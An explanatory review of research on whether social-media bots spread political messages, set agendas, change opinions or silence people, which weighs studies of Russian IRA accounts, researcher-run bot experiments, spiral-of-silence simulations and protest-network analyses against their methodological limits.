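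Findings conflict on how prominent bots are. In the Catalan referendum, Stella and colleagues found people more central than bots, while González-Bailón and De Domenico found unverified bots slightly more central than people. De Domenico worked on both studies. The difference may come from the methods, since the first study used PageRank among accounts with strong ties, while the second counted reposts across a larger network and treated verified bot-like accounts separately.

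*The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* covers Iran's 2021 presidential election. In the two main camps, the most reposted 1 per cent of accounts had average complete automation probabilities of 0.81 and 0.78 on Botometer. If these scores are accurate, most of these accounts were bots, but Botometer could have mislabelled busy campaigners.

Hays and colleagues list the studies by Shao, Vosoughi, Stella and González-Bailón among those whose conclusions depend on accurate bot detection. For example, if some people were mislabelled as bots, that could help explain why users in Shao and colleagues' data seemed to repost bots as readily as people.

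The evidence that prominent accounts help spread messages is more reliable, because researchers can identify these accounts by Twitter's verification badge or by counting reposts, without a bot detector. How much bots add to the spread of a message remains uncertain. Measuring it would require an experiment in which researchers chose at random which of a set of similar messages received bot reposts.

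### Do bots lead the news or follow it?

Bots could also draw attention to a subject if journalists or politicians took it up because it seemed popular. In *Social bots as agenda-builders*, Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues looked for this effect in 935,021 tweets about the midterm elections in Ohio, posted from May to November 2022. Their data included 32 campaign accounts and 47 newspaper accounts, and the team identified about 2,000 bots, according to WHIO-TV. Phillip Arceneaux told WOSU (2026) that bots "drove negative tone or salience [prominence] of issues" in every combination the team analysed.

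The order in which tweets appear is weak evidence that bots influence candidates. If petrol prices jump on Monday, bots might post about it within minutes and a candidate might do so on Tuesday, but both could simply be reacting to the price rise.

Other studies disagree about whether bots or people lead. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* found that in discussions of the 2019 Extinction Rebellion climate protests, bots affected people's behaviour more than people affected bots' behaviour while discussion was active. *Italian Twitter semantic network during the Covid-19 epidemic* found that in Italy in spring 2020, the number of tweets from bots mostly rose and fell with the number from all users, apart from two peaks in April.

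The answer may also depend on the subject. Zhao's *Who is Spreading Misinformation* compared the agendas of bots, leading news media and average users during the 2020 US election. On attempts to overturn the result, only the agendas of bots and leading media converged, while on the voting process, only those of bots and average users did. This doesn't show who was following whose agenda.

Some bots repeat what politicians say. *(Re)shaping online narratives* examined tweets about Trump's first impeachment and attributed to bots at least 26 to 28 per cent of those that used derogatory nicknames for Joe Biden, Nancy Pelosi and Adam Schiff, compared with 16 per cent for the nickname of the Republican Mitch McConnell. The bots did not choose the subject, but they could make the attacks on Trump's opponents more visible by repeating them.

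Bots that inflate likes and reposts on certain subjects seem unlikely to change what politicians talk about, judging by research on real engagement. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates in the 2020 and 2022 US elections. Divisive issues such as guns and abortion brought much more engagement than the economy or health care, but candidates who gained most from divisive issues were no more likely to discuss them. The study did not test bots or look at journalists.

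Researchers have recently started to follow stories beyond Twitter. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a paper by Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. Warren, Linvill and colleagues tracked the stories from social media into Google searches. A search is better evidence of attention than a repost, because people have usually seen or heard of a story before they look it up. But it doesn't show whether they believed the story or whether a bot was involved.

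## Do bots change what people think or say?

Accounts run by researchers have changed what some Twitter users posted and, in one experiment, shifted some people's political views. There is no comparable evidence that hostile bots have such effects. The best survey data, on Russian accounts in the 2016 US election, show no measurable change in opinions or votes, though a small change could have gone undetected.

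### From a post to an effect

A bot's post influences a reader only if the platform shows it, the reader notices it, and it changes what the reader believes or feels. To matter politically, it usually also has to change what the reader does, such as voting, speaking up or keeping quiet.

Most posts fail at one of these steps. Suppose a platform shows a botnet's posts 100,000 times. If readers notice the post in one in five of these views, one in 100 of the noticed posts changes how somebody feels, and one in ten of those people acts differently, the botnet has changed the behaviour of 20 people.

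A post can also affect people who don't believe it. The review *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* describes Emily Thorson's experiments on "belief echoes", in which a false claim continued to affect people's attitudes even though they knew it was false.

No kind of study covers all the steps.

| Kind of study | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey linked to people's Twitter feeds | Which posts people could have seen, and how their views or votes changed | Whether they noticed the posts, and whether the posts caused the changes |
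| Field experiment with researchers' own accounts | What people did or thought after contact with the accounts | Whether hostile bots have the same effect |
| Simulation | What would happen if people followed certain rules | Whether people follow those rules |
| Before-and-after study of conversations | Changes in tone, or in who reposts whom | Whether bots caused the changes |

### Russian accounts and American voters

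*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential campaign. A polling company surveyed them in April and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion tweets from the accounts these users followed and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to government influence campaigns. Like Dunn's team in the vaccine study, they counted posts that users could have seen, without confirming that users saw them.

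One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to the Russian accounts, an average of roughly 30,000 tweets each, or well over 100 a day. The median respondent had no exposures in any week of the last month before the election. On average, respondents' feeds that month contained four tweets a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Most of the Russian tweets reached respondents through reposts by ordinary accounts.

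People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures to the campaign as Democrats or independents. Most of the potential audience therefore already favoured Donald Trump, the candidate the campaign supported.

To look for effects on opinion, Eady and colleagues asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 on eight issues, such as the border wall with Mexico. Respondents also gave their general ideology, and placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales. The researchers found no evidence that people with more exposure had moved towards Trump's positions or had come to see the candidates as further apart.

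The study was precise enough to rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 measures (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If answers on an issue had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would rule out a shift of more than six points, but a shift of two or three points could have gone undetected.

The estimate for votes does not rule out an effect large enough to have reversed the result in Wisconsin. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure to the Russian tweets, compared with no exposure, changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. They point out that Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. But a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of about 0.4 per cent of voters would have reversed that result. The upper end of the interval is nearly twice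 that. They also call Wisconsin Trump's closest win, although his margins in Michigan and Pennsylvania were smaller.

The vote estimate alone can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a very close election. The better reason to doubt such an effect is that much of the exposure went to a few people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and people who had closer contact with the Russian accounts. In October and again in November 2017, they surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Using account records from Twitter, they found that 19 per cent had at some point interacted with the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Interaction included liking or reposting its tweets, following its accounts,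 and following someone who mentioned them.

The people who had interacted with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) before the first survey were most often very interested in politics and mainly followed politicians and commentators from their own side. For the people who interacted with IRA accounts, those interactions made up an average of only 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and reposts.

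Bail and colleagues measured six outcomes, including dislike of the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts a person followed. Interacting with the IRA had no significant effect on any of them. But the main comparison included only 44 people who first interacted with the IRA between the two surveys, against 1,106 who never did. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of that size, the study would have detected a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in four, and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. An effect of 0.4 would be enormous for political persuasion. Eady and colleagues cite a large experiment in which targeted political adverts changed opinions by about 0.01.

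The researchers also ran a larger comparison of 213 people who had interacted with the IRA between February 2016 and April 2018. They again found no movement towards the extremes, but they could use only one question, on ideology.

Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, found that the IRA's English-language accounts tweeted about a third less on Russian public holidays, which should have nothing to do with American politics. On 15 such holidays before the 2016 election, the Republicans' chance of winning, as implied by prices on an American betting market, was about one percentage point lower than on the days around them. The researchers consider this consistent with successful interference.

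This is weak evidence of an effect on voters. Betting prices reflect what traders expect, and the reduction was only about 200 tweets a day. Their absence would have had to lower Trump's chances within hours, and the effect would have had to disappear when the staff returned to work. Almond and colleagues suggest that the IRA may also have posted less on Facebook and Instagram on those days, which would make the true reduction larger. They found no effect of the holidays on the mood of English-language tweets or on early betting about the 2020 election.

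None of these three studies isolates the effect of bots, because the IRA used both staff and software. The holiday study probably provides the least evidence about automation, since a program can keep posting while its operator is at home.

### What researchers' own bots achieved

Experiments can establish cause more directly, because researchers decide who encounters which account. They can't ethically release hostile propaganda during an election, so they have used harmless or well-meant messages.

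For *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), students in Denmark built 39 bots that posed as residents of the San Francisco area. The bots followed people who were likely to follow them back. When somebody did, the other bots tried to get that person to follow them too, so many people followed several bots. By November 2014 the bots had about 25,000 followers.

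Over the next few weeks, the bots introduced eight hashtags that nobody had used before, such as #getyourflushot and #turkeyface, which invited people to edit a celebrity's face onto a turkey. The bots tweeted each hashtag, reposted one another and liked every tweet that used it. Real users reposted these messages, so the bots had some effect on what people posted.

The researchers wanted to know whether it matters how many different accounts a message comes from. In their simpler model, every exposure has the same chance of success, so the chance that someone reposts the message after k exposures is:

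P(repost) = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

Here ρ is the chance after one exposure. If it is 1 per cent, three exposures give a chance of about 3 per cent, whether they come from one bot or from three. In the other model, called complex contagion, the chance depends only on the number of different sources and rises quickly once that number reaches a threshold. Complex contagion fitted the data better, which suggests that ten bots can have more influence than one bot that posts ten times as often, because they look like ten people who agree.

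The researchers did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or several, so those who followed many of the bots may simply have been more willing to follow and repost anyone.

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, ran a randomized experiment on 242 white men who had directed a racist slur at another Twitter user. He sent most of them a single reply asking them to remember that such language hurts real people, and sent the control group nothing. The replies came from accounts with a cartoon picture of a white or a black man and with either about 500 followers, which Munger had bought, or almost none.

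Only the white accounts with many followers had a significant effect. In the week after the reply, the men they replied to used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the difference was 0.11 times a day, and after two months it was no longer detectable. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the first month.

This is some of the best evidence that a false identity can change behaviour, and it suggests that bought followers may help. But Munger doesn't report a test of whether the popular white accounts did significantly better than the others, and each group had only about 50 people. The effect appeared only among men who gave neither a name nor a photograph on their profiles. Among the rest, a reply from a black account with few followers was followed by more use of the slur. Munger calls the accounts bots, but he picked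 the targets by hand, so the study is better evidence of how people respond to a speaker's apparent identity than of the effects of automation.

In a 2017 experiment, Chris Bail's team, which later studied the IRA, paid a random selection of Republicans and Democrats to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but that change was not statistically significant.

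The result may not hold elsewhere. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* compares it with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from the opposing side made people less hostile to that side. The Facebook study used news outlets rather than opinion leaders, which may explain the difference. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election. None of eight measures of attitudes changed noticeably. If a cut that large has so little effect, a few extra posts from bots would probably have even less.

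People can also block bots. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes experiments in which bots with visible political leanings followed randomly chosen users, who were more likely to block bots from the other side. Opponents may therefore block a bot designed to persuade them before reading any of its posts.

Bots that write with language models don't seem to have overcome this resistance. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* describes bots that replied to people's non-political tweets in January 2023 and encouraged them to follow the news. The effects were small and mostly limited to people who were already interested in politics.

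These experiments show that bots can influence people under favourable conditions. The researchers spent weeks gathering followers, paid people to follow an account or wrote to selected people directly. Hostile botnets such as fox8 often lack such access to an audience. Getting someone to repost a joke about a turkey is also easier than changing their vote. But hostile operators can lie, threaten people and run thousands of accounts for years, so they could have more influence than the experiments found.

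### How a few bots could silence a majority

Researchers can use simulations to test hostile strategies without harming anyone. Many of these simulations build on the "spiral of silence", Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who think they are in the minority tend to keep quiet, which makes their opinion look even rarer.

In *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), Björn Ross and colleagues added bots to a simulation of this process. The simulated people could become more or less willing to speak, but their opinions never changed. In a highly polarised network, bots that made up 2 to 4 per cent of the participants were enough to make their side dominant in about two out of three cases.

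A much simpler version shows how this can happen. Imagine an online group of 100 people who can all see each other's posts. Of these, 55 support a new cycle lane and 45 oppose it. In each round, people check what share of active accounts agree with them, and stop posting if it is below their personal threshold. The threshold is 54 per cent for ten supporters, 50 per cent for 15 and 40 per cent for 20, while the other ten always post. For all the opponents, it is 40 per cent.

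Without bots, visible support is 55 per cent and everybody keeps talking. Then someone adds three bots that always oppose the cycle lane.

| Round | Supporters posting | Opponents posting | Bots | Visible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 3 | 53% |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 3 | 48% |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 3 | 38% |
| 4 | 10 | 45 | 3 | 17% |

The bots directly silence only the ten most cautious supporters. When those ten stop speaking up, the next 15 stop too, and so on, until the supporters look like a small minority even though they are a majority of the group.

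The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If the most cautious supporters needed to see 53 per cent support rather than 54, the three bots would change nothing. The example also assumes that people can't tell bots from neighbours, that they learn about public opinion only from this group, and that nobody becomes more determined when outnumbered. Real people also hear opinions at work and at home, and can read opinion polls. Such a simulation shows that a few bots could silence a majority, but not how often the conditions for this occur.

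Marijn Keijzer and Michael Mäs (2021) used a different model to ask whether bots need many connections to influence people. Their model builds on one by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which every person has a list of traits, such as opinions and tastes. The more traits two people share, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one copies a trait from the other. A bot never changes its traits.

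Suppose Lena and her friend Tom share four of five traits, so they interact 80 per cent of the time. If a bot changes one of the shared traits in Lena, she and Tom still interact 60 per cent of the time, and she may pass the new opinion on to him. If the bot is so active that it wins Lena over completely and changes all four, she and Tom have nothing in common and stop interacting, so the bot can no longer reach Tom through her.

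In this model, weakly connected bots can therefore spread their views further than well-connected ones, which is a reason not to assume that bots on the edge of a network have no influence. But the result depends on the rule that people learn only from those who resemble them. If Tom sometimes listened to people he had nothing in common with, Lena could still influence him.

### Bots and protest movements

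Some researchers think bots can harm a movement without changing anyone's opinion. In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. They examined whether activists who had more contact with bots at the height of the protests were less closely connected with one another afterwards.

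The team mapped who reposted whom on 7 and 8 June 2020, when the online discussion peaked, and again on 1 and 2 September. For each of 3,291 people, they measured clustering, the share of pairs of a person's contacts who are connected with each other. For example, four contacts form six possible pairs, so if three of those pairs are connected, clustering is 0.5. The team measured bot exposure by counting the links between those contacts and bots. They left out the person's own links to bots because people choose those themselves.

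Greater bot exposure in June was associated with a larger fall in clustering by September. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in several hundred tightly connected communities. In both cases, the decline was concentrated among people who had strongly supported the movement beforehand. The researchers conclude that bots "corrode the relational fabric" of activism.

The association between bot exposure and lost links could simply reflect how active people were during the protests. Suppose one activist's contacts repost almost everything in June, which creates 20 links among them and 50 with bots. Another activist's contacts are quieter and have five links among them and ten with bots. By September, activity has returned to normal and both groups have five links among their members. The first group had more bot exposure and lost more links, but only because its members had been unusually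 active in June. Li and colleagues controlled for how connected people were in early May, before the protests, but they don't list how connected people were in June among their controls.

Their own results also complicate the claim that bots dissolve ties. In the model that corrects for overlap between people's networks, more exposure to bots was associated with lower clustering among strong supporters but higher clustering among everyone else. The researchers describe the second relationship as flatter, but the figure they report is positive and statistically significant. If bots made conversation less rewarding in general, one would expect both groups to lose ties.

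The study may also have mistaken people for bots. Li and colleagues used Botometer, with a threshold of 0.65, and a classifier of their own to label 55 per cent of the 92,078 accounts at the core of the protest network as bots. Stricter thresholds reduced the share to as little as 42 per cent and produced similar results. Even 42 per cent is very high, and Botometer often misclassifies very active users as bots. If many of these accounts belonged to enthusiastic protesters who went back to other subjects after June, "bot exposure" would partly measure contact with those people.

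The same team's earlier study of the Extinction Rebellion protests, first released as *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024), also compared people who had interacted with bots to similar people who had not. Those who had interacted with bots later tweeted more negatively but did not become less engaged.

Matching people in this way is better than a plain comparison because it removes differences that the researchers recorded, such as how often people tweeted before, but it can't remove the ones they didn't. Someone who replies to a bot during an argument may already be angrier than a similar user who scrolls past, and would probably have written angrier tweets the next day anyway.

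Together, the two studies suggest that bots might make activism less pleasant and activists less closely connected. A firmer test would compare activists whose exposure to bots differed by accident or at random. For example, if a platform happened to remove a botnet in some cities a week before others, researchers could compare activists in the two groups of cities.

### What happens when people suspect bots

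The belief that bots are everywhere can also affect people who have never encountered one. Eady and colleagues end their study of the 2016 election by suggesting that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effect "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Debate about Russian interference led some people to question whether Trump had legitimately won. Eady and colleagues suggest that this distrust may also have made Americans more willing to accept claims of fraud in 2020.

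This is plausible, but their study didn't measure trust in elections. Trump also spent months telling supporters that the 2020 election would be rigged, which seems a more direct cause of those beliefs. News about Russian interference covered hacked emails as well as fake accounts, so it would be hard to say how much distrust came from the accounts.

Suspecting that an account is a bot can also protect people from its influence. In an experiment reported in *"I agree with you, bot!"*, by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, Americans said they were more willing to engage with Twitter accounts that looked human, but only if the accounts shared their politics. Munger likewise expected his rebukes to have less effect if people realised they came from bots, but only three of his 242 subjects accused the accounts of being bots.

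Suspecting that some accounts are bots could make people more or less willing to speak. In the cycle-lane example, supporters who suspected that some of their opponents were bots might ignore them and keep posting. But people tend to suspect accounts they disagree with, so they might also dismiss real neighbours as bots. Others might leave the discussion because they see no point in arguing with software. Neither Wischnewski's experiment nor Munger's tested whether suspicion makes people speak up or fall silent. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a discussion group that some members might be bots, and counting how many people in each half keep posting.
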